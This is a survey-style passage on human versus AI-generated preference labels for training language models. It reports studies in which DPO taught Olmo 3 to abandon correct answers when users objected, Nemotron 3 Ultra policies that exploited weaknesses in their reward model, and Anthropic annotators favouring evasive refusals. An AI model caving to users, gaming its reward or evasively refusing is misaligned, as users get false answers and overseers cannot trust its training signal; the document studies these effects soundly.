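The belief that synthetic preference data work best in open recipes comes largely from an earlier study from the same institute. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 14 public preference datasets. They averaged its scores over six categories: factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The table gives a selection, and its last column shows the average without safety.

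| Dataset | Labels | Pairs | Average | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | none | none | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
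| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |

UltraFeedback has the highest average whether or not safety is included, but the ranking of the human datasets changes. Chatbot Arena, which uses public votes, ranks last among them when safety is included, because training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3. It ranks first among them when safety is excluded.

None of these rows isolates the effect of the labels, because prompts, answers and sizes all differ. The two AlpacaFarm datasets look the most comparable, since they come from the same project, but the AI-labelled one has twice as many pairs. Neither moved the model far from its starting point. Lee and colleagues dropped their Reddit data because of the same problem. Among the human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer matched HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, with a seventeenth as many pairs.

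Ivison and colleagues noticed that in both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, the labeller rates several qualities of an answer separately. For UltraFeedback, averaging those ratings gave a score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 when using its single overall rating. The Tülu 3 team took the same approach, with four ratings per answer.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found a similar ranking in a more recent comparison, which trained several newer models on five open datasets with identical settings. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the Tülu 3 pairs raised the average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 54.0, while UltraFeedback raised it to 51.4 and NVIDIA's human-labelled HelpSteer data to only 50.4.

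They then examined the pairs and found reasons for HelpSteer's low score that have little to do with who labelled it. An AI judge rated 35% of HelpSteer's prompts average or worse. A separate reward model gave the two answers in a typical HelpSteer pair nearly the same score, which leaves DPO little to learn from. The reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs in each of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, so by this measure the human labels were no noisier than the AI ones.

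Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix from the best pairs in all five datasets. They kept pairs that had good prompts and labels the reward model agreed with, then added more maths, coding and instruction-following pairs. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 data, and raised the Llama model's average to 56.0. They chose what to add after seeing where a first version did badly on the same benchmarks, so part of that gain may be specific to those tests. But UltraMix also beat the Tülu 3 data on all seven other models they tried.

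### Pairs that need no labeller

Even an AI labeller may be unnecessary if the two answers come from models of clearly different ability. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between the answers, which they call the delta. Neither answer has to be as good as what the policy can already write.

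A small experiment on formatting illustrates this. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. But DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned that more headings were better, and it used far more than the three in the preferred answers. When both answers in a pair had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average.

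The main test used the Tülu 3 prompts and the 8B SFT model, but not the 22-model pool or GPT-4o. Qwen 2.5 3B, which is about as capable as the model being trained, wrote every chosen answer, and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. Training on the official Tülu 3 pairs raised the SFT model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0, and training on the new pairs raised it to 63.4. Skipping GPT-4o's ratings saved about $10,000.

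Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for simple linear classifiers. Each classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends on its cosine similarity $\alpha$ to the true one. Let $\alpha_0$ belong to the student, $\alpha_c$ to the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ to the weaker teacher that supplies the rejected ones. Given enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student very probably improves if

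$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,s>0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing errors.

A student with $\alpha_0=0.7$ is right 75% of the time, and teachers with 0.3 and 0.1 are right 60% and 53% of the time. The first term is $0.2\times0.51$, or about 0.10, so the student improves as long as $s$ is below about 0.15. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero. The difference between the teachers still points towards the right answer, even though imitating either one would make the student worse.

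The method has practical limits. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved with the size of the delta up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The policy got worse when the preferred answers came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, all of which are much stronger than the 8B policy. With those two pairings, DPO made both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely, and the researchers suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour.

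They also had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the best run to test what an AI labeller would add. Its labels matched the rule, which always prefers the larger model's answer, on 80.5% of pairs. The policy trained on its labels averaged 62.9, half a point below the one trained with the rule. Unlike the regeneration test, this test kept the answers fixed. It shows that about one label in five can change with little effect on the average score, at least when the answers differ clearly in quality.

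That condition limits what we can conclude from the result about human labels. When the gap between two answers is wide, almost any competent labeller can pick the better one, so a careful expert adds little. An expert could matter more when both answers are strong and one contains a subtle error, but such pairs are rare in a dataset built by matching a strong model with a weak one.

### Olmo 3 and the recipes of 2026

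The Allen Institute used delta learning in its next major release. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reasoning models, called Think, and ordinary assistants, called Instruct. For the Think models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, with no labeller. The developers chose this method because the Tülu 3 pipeline needs a varied pool of models, and few models with openly readable reasoning were available.

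Further SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered the 7B Think model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with weak ones, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The developers suggest that imitating these answers didn't help because the model had already trained on better examples.

For the Instruct models, the developers first tried to modernise the Tülu 3 pipeline with newer answer models and GPT-4.1 as the labeller. The SFT model averaged 51.9. Training it on the older OLMo 2 preference data raised the average to 55.5, and the modernised data raised it to only 55.4. The developers attribute this to the new answer models all being so good that chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. Including some answers from weak models in each set raised the average to 56.3. Always rejecting the lowest-rated answer, instead of picking a lower-rated one at random as Tülu 3 had, raised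 it to 57.4.

The final Instruct dataset has about 260,000 pairs. Roughly half are delta pairs and half have GPT-4.1 labels, with 10,000 multi-turn conversations added. Combining the two main kinds worked better than using either alone.

People still made one important correction, to answer length. Chosen answers were often much longer than rejected ones, both where GPT-4.1 had picked them and where they came from the larger model, which wrote more. For chat prompts and multi-turn conversations, the developers removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. This lowered scores on some benchmarks, especially in maths, but when staff tried the models themselves, they almost always preferred the more concise one. The developers kept the filter, so human preference decided which model the institute released, even though no one had labelled a training pair by hand. The more concise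 model also did better later in reinforcement learning.

Open models from 2026 continue to rely on automatic labels. *Jais 2* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models, rewrote prompts from public preference collections and had a frontier model criticise each answer and supply a preferred one. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), which covers a Portuguese model for text and images, used automated preference annotations because its developers found too little suitable public data. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate DPO datasets for its 8B and 32B models, and both datasets are public. Anyone with a budget for annotators could have people relabel open pairs like these and train a model on the human labels, which would provide the missing comparison.

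### Habits that pass through the pairs

Average scores can miss what a policy picks up from the models used to create its training data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) looked at which brands models recommend. Where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tülu's picks 8 points towards GPT-4o's (90% interval 2 to 14), although the Tülu 3 pairs contain almost no explicit examples of these brands. The measure is approximate because the researchers had to query a later release of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data.

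A more serious problem is that models sometimes give up a correct answer when a user objects. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models 1,000 factual questions that they could answer correctly, then told them in 11 ways that their answers were wrong. Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

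Most of the increase came from the delta pairs. Qwen3 32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and DPO taught the policy that difference along with the difference in quality. Training on the delta pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Pairs with GPT-4.1 labels had less than half the effect of the full dataset, probably because their chosen answers came from many models, some of which give in less often.

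The official Tülu 3 pairs, most of which GPT-4o had labelled, slightly reduced the habit. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen3 models, the habit more than doubled from its level after SFT. Removing the labeller therefore had a drawback here that a benchmark average wouldn't show.

Human labels on the Qwen3 pairs would probably not have prevented the behaviour. Blank and colleagues found no examples of it in the Olmo 3 data, and filtering out the most suspicious pairs barely helped. An annotator comparing two ordinary answers would nearly always pick the 32B model's, which was already labelled as preferred.

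## The case that human labels carry something AI labels lack: Nemotron and HelpSteer

The case for human labels rests on pairs of good answers where only a careful or expert reader notices which is better. Much of the public evidence comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which pays people to label preference data, publishes it as HelpSteer, and uses it to train its open Nemotron models.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, argue that the labeller's accuracy limits the quality of an AI-labelled dataset. GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback, scored 86.0% on RewardBench, a public test of picking the better of two answers. The best reward models trained on careful human labels scored much higher. GPT-4 also favours its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Wang and colleagues know of no evidence on how a model told to act as an expert in a specialist subject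 compares with a real expert.

Companies also have a legal reason to pay human annotators. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output, so training on GPT-4's labels carries a legal risk. This reason has weakened because strong open-weight models can now do the labelling. NVIDIA uses such models, including Kimi K3 in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), to generate much of its other training data.

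### How NVIDIA collected the labels

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the data vendor Scale AI. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT. The researchers removed prompts that contained code or were not in English, because the annotators weren't expected to judge them. Two sources, usually NVIDIA's own models, answered each prompt.

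At least three annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2, two more annotators rated the answer, and the researchers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most closely. The vendor reviewed every annotation by hand at least twice. About half of all annotations were left out of the dataset.

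Four months later, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released a second kind of label from the same project in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. After rating two answers, annotators compared them on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and wrote down their reasons. The scale had no zero, so they had to choose one unless neither answer was valid. The researchers kept the three closest scores and rounded their average, so scores of −1, 2, 2 and 3 would become 2. They discarded a pair if even the closest three scores were too far apart. Scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be discarded because the closest three span four points.

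For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA added specialist annotators. Those who judged science and mathematics prompts needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed software engineering experience, and a translation company supplied fluent speakers for languages other than English. Annotators could search the internet but could not consult a language model.

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2-Preference | HelpSteer3-Preference |
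|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,681 prompts, two answers each | 7,118 pairs | 40,476 pairs |
| Label | Five ratings per answer | Preference and strength | Preference and strength |
| Annotators | About 1,000, United States | Through Scale AI | Over 6,400, from 77 countries and regions |
| Annotators per item | At least 3 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Languages | English | English | English and 13 others |
| Code | Removed | Removed | 14 programming languages |
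| Written reasons | No | Yes | Yes, 10 to 50 words |
| Final agreement | 0.79 (helpfulness) | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The last row gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. These high figures describe the data left after the researchers discarded disagreements. In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement on the raw labels was 0.49. Dropping outlying marks and pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.84, and dropping the 22% of remaining pairs that averaged to a tie raised it to 0.88. The filtering gives a reward model cleaner data, but it also removes many of the close calls where human judgement might have added most.

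Careful labelling seems to help. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B model on each of four human-labelled datasets. It scored 88.8 on RewardBench with HelpSteer2, 79.1 with Open Assistant, 73.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 66.1 with the first HelpSteer, in which only one person had rated each answer. HelpSteer2 also had newer and better answers, so the labels don't explain all of the difference.

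Still, the gap matters for the studies that favour AI labels. Lee and colleagues took the human labels for their dialogue tasks from Anthropic's dataset, so their AI labels may have tied with human labels that were not very good. However, NVIDIA's comparison shows only that some human labels are better than others, because all four of its datasets had human labels and it did not test AI labels on the same answers.

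### Ten thousand human labels behind a large synthetic set

*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA trained the 340-billion-parameter model it released in June 2024. The company used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for SFT and half from HelpSteer2. The table gives the largest share of the data they could have made up at each stage, assuming that all the human SFT examples went into the general SFT stage and that both rounds of preference training included all of HelpSteer2.

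| Stage | Examples | Human-annotated, at most | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on code | 800,000 | 0 | 0% |
| General SFT | 200,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Reward model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| DPO | 160,000 | 10,000 | 6% |
| RPO | 300,000 | 10,000 | 3% |

People annotated about 1.4% of the 1.46 million examples used in SFT and preference training, counting each human example once. This fits NVIDIA's statement that over 98% were synthetic. The 800,000 code examples make up much of the synthetic data, and without them the human share is about 3%.

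The human labels had more influence than these shares suggest, because NVIDIA trained the reward model only on them and then used it to help choose the rest of the data. The model scored synthetic conversations, and NVIDIA dropped those below a threshold. It also ranked the answers in most of the later preference pairs, except where NVIDIA could check them against a known solution or with a short program. For DPO, NVIDIA used it to select pairs whose chosen answer scored highly.

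RPO, which stands for reward-aware preference optimization, uses the reward model's scores as well as its rankings. Let $a$ be the gap between two answers in the policy's implied reward, the quantity that DPO tries to increase, and let $b$ be the gap between the reward model's scores. The loss is

$$\sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)}+\big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

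which falls to zero when $a=b$. If the reward model puts two good answers only 0.2 apart, RPO stops once the policy's gap is also 0.2. DPO would keep pushing them apart and might teach the policy to avoid a perfectly good answer. After three rounds of RPO, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, had risen from 61.7 to 79.9.

NVIDIA had first used a language model to rank the pairs. It asked the model twice, once with the answers in each order, and kept a pair only if the verdict stayed the same. NVIDIA switched to the reward model after comparing the two on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench where the answers are hardest to tell apart. The reward model was right 87% of the time and the language model 54%.

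The best argument for human labels in NVIDIA's work is that about 10,000 careful ones produced a labeller that beat a general-purpose model on the pairs that matter most. But the general-purpose model scored only 54% on Chat-Hard. Two versions of GPT-4 score 74% and 75% in the same report, so a better AI labeller would have closed more than half of the gap with the labeller trained on human labels.

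The comparison is also between a model trained to judge answers and one that was only prompted to do so, so the advantage may come from the training rather than the human labels. The results that Wang, Dong and colleagues list for other developers' models suggest that training accounts for some of it. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model whose training data included GPT-4's output, scored 76.8 on Chat-Hard, slightly above GPT-4 itself. Its overall score of 90.8 also beat the 88.8 of the much larger Llama 3 model trained on HelpSteer2, although the Llama model scored higher on Chat-Hard, with 80.3.

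Separating the two explanations would require training the 340B model on AI labels for the same HelpSteer2 answers, which NVIDIA doesn't report doing. The recipe shows that 10,000 human labels were enough to steer a very large synthetic dataset, but it doesn't show that they were necessary.

### Ratings, comparisons and written reasons

Earlier datasets couldn't settle whether it is better to have people rate each answer or choose between two. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference cover the same prompts and answers, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could compare the two methods by training Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label.

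A model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench. One trained on the choices with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5. The ordinary loss ignores how strongly annotators preferred an answer, so the researchers multiplied it by the strength $m$, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$-\,m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

When the scores differ by 0.8, a slight preference gives a loss of 0.37 and a strong one gives 1.11, so strong preferences have three times as much effect on training. Weighting the loss this way raised the test score to 92.7, about level with the ratings. Training first on the ratings and then on the choices gave 93.7, which suggests that each kind of label contains information the other lacks. Moving the model's weights further in the direction of the second round's changes gave 94.1, the highest of more than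 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. By May 2025 the leading models had passed 95%, and NVIDIA's researchers had stopped using the test.

Training on the annotators' written reasons didn't help. A model trained to write out an annotator's reasoning before naming the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained in the same format to name only the better answer scored 90.0. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues caution that they had fewer than 7,000 free-form examples, and that more structured explanations might work better.

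They also found that RewardBench favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. Their closest rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had GPT-4 judgements in its training data. It led by 11 to 19 points on the Chat-Hard questions where GPT-4 had decided the right answer, but by only about 1 or 2 points where people had decided it. RewardBench scores can therefore understate the value of human labels. But the rival was still slightly ahead on all three human-judged sets, so the AI labels in its training data had evidently not made it worse at predicting human judgements.

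These comparisons all vary how a model learns from human labels, and none of the main ones replaces those labels with AI labels. The policies trained in them still help to explain a result from the open recipes. Llama 3.1 70B started at 55.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge. DPO on the human-labelled pairs lowered its score to 52.9 at best, while reinforcement learning against the reward model trained on the same labels raised it to 85.0. Reinforcement learning also made its answers about a quarter longer, but its score on a benchmark that corrects for length rose from 38.1 to 57.6.

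The Tülu 3 team's synthetic mix beat HelpSteer2 in a comparison of DPO datasets. If human labels are more useful for training a reward model than for DPO, that comparison understates their value.

### Specialists and what they look for

HelpSteer3-Preference comes closer to testing human labels against AI labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained reward models on their own data and on three older datasets, starting each time from Llama 3.3 70B. Two of the older datasets, INF-ORM-Preference and Skywork-Preference, combine HelpSteer2 with other collections, some of them labelled by AI. They tested the reward models on RM-Bench, in which the worse answer contains a deliberately inserted error, and on JudgeBench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones.

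| Training data | Labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | Human | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | Human | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | Human | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Human | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | Human and AI | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | Human and AI | 73.6 | 64.9 |

Every human-labelled set beat both mixed ones. This is consistent with human labels being better, but the datasets also have different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The best scores also come from parts of HelpSteer3, not the full dataset. The full dataset has more than four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2-Preference and includes thousands of specialist labels, but it beat HelpSteer2-Preference by only 1.2 points on one test and 0.3 on the other.

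The multilingual part did so well on RM-Bench largely because its reward model was much less swayed by the style of an answer, in particular its length. When a short correct answer was paired with a long incorrect one, the multilingual model picked the correct one 78% of the time and the English model 60%. Both were trained on human labels, but the labels came from different annotators, hired by different vendors, who judged different prompts. A gap that wide makes it hard to generalize about what human labels contain.

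The software engineers' labels are the clearest example of human data containing something a benchmark doesn't measure. A reward model trained only on the code part scored 54.8 on JudgeBench's coding questions, while one trained only on the science part scored 66.7. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect the cause was their guidelines, which told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an accepted style, as well as whether it worked. JudgeBench's coding questions come from programming contests, where only correctness counts.

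An engineer who has to maintain the code would care about comments too, so the labels may well be better than the score implies. But this preference was in the written guidelines before labelling began, and a developer could put the same guidelines in an AI labeller's prompt. The prompt can't supply judgement about cases the guidelines don't cover, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of that judgement the engineers added.

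Wang, Zeng and colleagues then trained policies with the reward models. The starting model scored 62.4 on Arena Hard. Training with the English reward model raised this to 87.0, and training with NVIDIA's older reward model, based on HelpSteer2, raised it to 80.7. The multilingual reward model, which had the best RM-Bench score, raised it only to 69.8. Each run used the prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the runs differed in prompts as well as reward models. Still, the result fits Lee and colleagues' 2023 finding that the more accurate reward model did not always produce the better policy.

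### The reward models behind Nemotron 3

NVIDIA continued to use human labels in its next generation of models, but it now uses them to train a judge that reasons. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the reward model starts out as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from China. It reads two answers, writes about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

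$$R=-10\,I-|\hat h_1-h_1|-|\hat h_2-h_2|-|\hat r-r|$$

where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $r$ are the scores and ranking in the training data, the hats mark the model's predictions, and $I$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data give two answers 4 and 2, with a ranking of 2. A prediction of 4, 3 and 2 earns −1. A model that preferred the wrong answer and predicted 2, 4 and 5 would earn −7.

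The training data came from three sources: HelpSteer3, a subset of Arena's public votes licensed for commercial use, and a synthetic safety set. The human labels come from both screened annotators and anonymous users. NVIDIA used synthetic data for safety, where one might most expect a company to want human values in the labels. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which covers a related model, reuses the mixture.

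*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) again lists HelpSteer3 and Arena votes, and adds "more recently collected human preference data", so NVIDIA was still collecting human labels after HelpSteer3. The reward model could now also judge by written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide the policy on subjects such as safety and the model's own identity.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly found and exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was smaller or less capable. The developers responded by building a bigger reward model from Ultra itself and using more training data, though the paper doesn't identify who labelled the additional data. When a round of training revealed a weakness in the policy, they could also give the reward model a new written principle without retraining it, so written rules can replace some of the new labels that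 were once needed.

Nemotron 3.5 Super, released in October 2026, still combines RLHF with training on checkable tasks. NVIDIA updated the data for both with more recent collections, which may or may not include new human labels.

NVIDIA doesn't describe a Nemotron 3 reward model trained on AI labels instead of human ones, so Nemotron 3's success, like the 340B model's, shows only that a recipe with human labels works. NVIDIA keeps paying for human labels, which suggests that its developers think they help, and the developers can run tests they don't publish. But a company may also keep part of a working recipe because nobody has had time to try removing it.

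### What developers disclose

Lambert's textbook advises newcomers to begin with AI feedback, but he doesn't think AI feedback has fully replaced human data. The advice is consistent with that view because human labels are expensive and hard to buy. According to his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a typical smaller contract costs around $500,000, and the buyer throws out much of the first batches while revising the instructions. Vendors favour customers with big budgets and well-known names. The answers being labelled should also come from a recent version of the model in training, so a team that isn't ready when the labels arrive may never make good use of them.

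Many new teams therefore skip human labels altogether. Some may have done so because they lacked the money or the contacts, without finding out whether human labels would have helped, so the large number of open recipes without human labels is a weaker argument for AI labels than it seems.

Lambert also writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In the lecture he says "very few", and names HelpSteer as the best example. The softer wording seems right, because NVIDIA published HelpSteer2, the only human preference data used to train the 340B reward model, and Wang, Dong and colleagues printed the annotators' guidelines in full. For Nemotron 3, the company promised in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) to release all the data it has the right to redistribute, so some data may not be released.

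The leading closed labs reveal much less. In *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI confirmed that it used RLHF but withheld how it built its datasets, citing competition and safety. In 2026, Lambert still describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, but outsiders can't check whether the labels reflect it or whether the models learned what the labels contained.

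Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, directly or through vendors, although they had the strongest language models. This is indirect evidence that human labels carry something AI labels lack, since the companies must have thought the work worth paying for. But specialists can also write prompts, solve hard problems or check finished models, and job advertisements don't show how many of them were choosing between two answers.

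## The case for a few human labels guiding many AI labels

NVIDIA used 10,000 human-annotated examples to help select and rank a much larger set of synthetic answers. People who hold the third view want to get more out of each human label in this way, by using it to show an AI labeller how to judge or to correct the labeller's mistakes.

### Dividing the labels by subject

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the first prominent hybrid, trained a reward model on 135,296 comparisons in which people picked the more helpful answer and 182,831 in which a language model picked the less harmful one. People supplied 43% of the labels, a far larger share than in later hybrids.

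For each harmlessness comparison, the AI labeller received the conversation, both answers and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. Its probabilities for the two answers became a soft label. In one version the labeller wrote out its reasoning first, which pushed nearly all its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, so a label of 99% became 60%.

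Anthropic had earlier asked annotators to choose the more harmless answer, and they often chose evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". Correcting this with human labels would require new labels from annotators, but with AI labels the company could rewrite the principles and rerun the labeller.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. The AI-feedback policy started from a model already tuned on safer answers, while the other started from a plain pretrained model. The crowdworkers were also told to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones when both were harmless, and the human training labels dated from before that rule. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed human and AI labels within each quality, but they wanted to show that the method worked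 without human harmlessness labels.

### How Skywork-Reward-V2 spreads human judgement

Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) uses human labels inside the AI labelling process. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Many of the existing labels came from AI and many were wrong, so the researchers had to decide which to keep.

The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. It worked as follows:

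1. Language models describe each pair. They record the type of task, whether one answer is objectively better, how controversial the choice is and what a user would want, and they write a guideline for judging that particular pair.
2. Annotators check a small set of pairs and correct both the labels and the descriptions. These are the "gold" pairs.
3. AI labellers mark a larger set, the "silver" pairs, and a reward model trains on them.
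4. The researchers test the reward model on the gold pairs. Where it does badly, they fetch similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
5. AI labellers mark the fetched pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Several models each answer more than once, and the combined vote becomes the label.

The number of pairs fetched in step 4 depends on $p$, the probability the reward model gives to the correct answer of a gold pair:

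$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5\end{cases}$$

If the reward model picks the right answer with 90% confidence, the researchers fetch one similar pair. They fetch four if it picks the right answer with 60% confidence, and eight if it picks the wrong one. For example, if it prefers a confident but mistaken answer about drug doses, the AI labellers receive eight similar pairs and can see how a person judged the original before they label the new ones.

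The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without any human labelling. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers kept the label. If not, AI labellers chose the label, again with gold pairs as examples. The researchers also trained a separate reward model on the gold pairs alone. They kept pairs when this model and either the first-stage model or the AI labellers agreed with the original label. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling. The final training set had 26 million pairs.

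Liu and colleagues put the number of human-checked pairs at under 500,000, or less than 2% of the final set. The true number may be much lower, because a team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total.

### What the human labels added

Repeating the whole project without people would have taken too long, so the main ablation covers one round. The researchers started with a reward model trained on a seed dataset and added a random sample of public pairs, which they filtered in different ways. They then averaged each new reward model's scores on several benchmarks.

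Filtering by AI labellers alone added 0.1 points, which could be random variation in training. Filtering by people gave a score 2.3 points above the seed model. Putting human-checked examples in the AI labellers' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using AI labellers alone. The examples helped less than having people mark the pairs, but the same examples can guide labels on millions of other pairs.

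All the filters used the same sample of prompts and answers, so this comparison is closer to an ablation of labels than anything in the Tülu 3 or Nemotron reports. But it covers only one round and evaluates reward models, not policies.

An experiment in the appendix extends the comparison to all eight rounds. In the table, "kept" means the reward model trained on the pairs that passed the filter, and "flipped" means it also trained on the rejected pairs with their labels reversed.

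| Round | No filtering | Human-guided, kept | Human-guided, kept and flipped | AI only, kept | AI only, kept and flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

By the eighth round, human guidance added 4.8 points without flipping and 8.5 with it. Flipping reverses the labels of pairs the filter rejects, so it helps the reward model when those labels are wrong. It added 4 points when people had guided the process and almost nothing when they hadn't. This suggests that the AI-only filter was poor at finding wrong labels, which helps to explain the gain from human guidance. In a separate check on the second stage, people agreed with 92% of the flips chosen by the project's two reward models but only 60% of those chosen by two older ones.

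The AI-only arm still had some human help, because it filtered the same pairs that the human-guided process had collected in each round. An arm with no human influence might have done worse.

However, the AI labellers were models from 2024 and 2025, and Liu and colleagues say they could not afford to run the newest reasoning models on the whole dataset. A single judge combining all their labelling models averaged 86.0 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for their best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. The combined judge did better on tests of factual and logical correctness and worse on most of the others. Today's models might need less human guidance as labellers than the table suggests, at least where answers can be checked.

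The researchers also trained policies with the finished reward models. A Llama 3.1 8B policy averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after SFT. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 40.9 with the new 8B reward model and to 34.4 with the best of Skywork's older ones. But the researchers didn't train a policy with the AI-only reward model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the human labels.

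### Annotators who worked with AI

In a second ablation, the same annotators labelled three similar samples of pairs under different working conditions, and the researchers added each sample to the seed data.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average | Gain over seed |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (seed model) | 71.0 | none |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
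| Also search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Unaided human labels produced a gain of only 0.4 points. That gain could come from the choice of sample, because reward models trained on the three samples differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators started. Most of the improvement appeared only when annotators could use AI and search.

The best "human" arm was a collaboration between people and AI. Language models wrote the guideline for each pair, and for many factual questions they also judged whether each answer was correct before the annotator saw it. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run any code, but they made the final decision.

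This makes it hard to tell how much the people contributed. An AI labeller with the same guidelines, a search engine and a way to run code might have found many of the same errors, but the ablation didn't test one. Some of the AI labellers could search the web late in the project, but those used at the start were mostly ordinary chat models.

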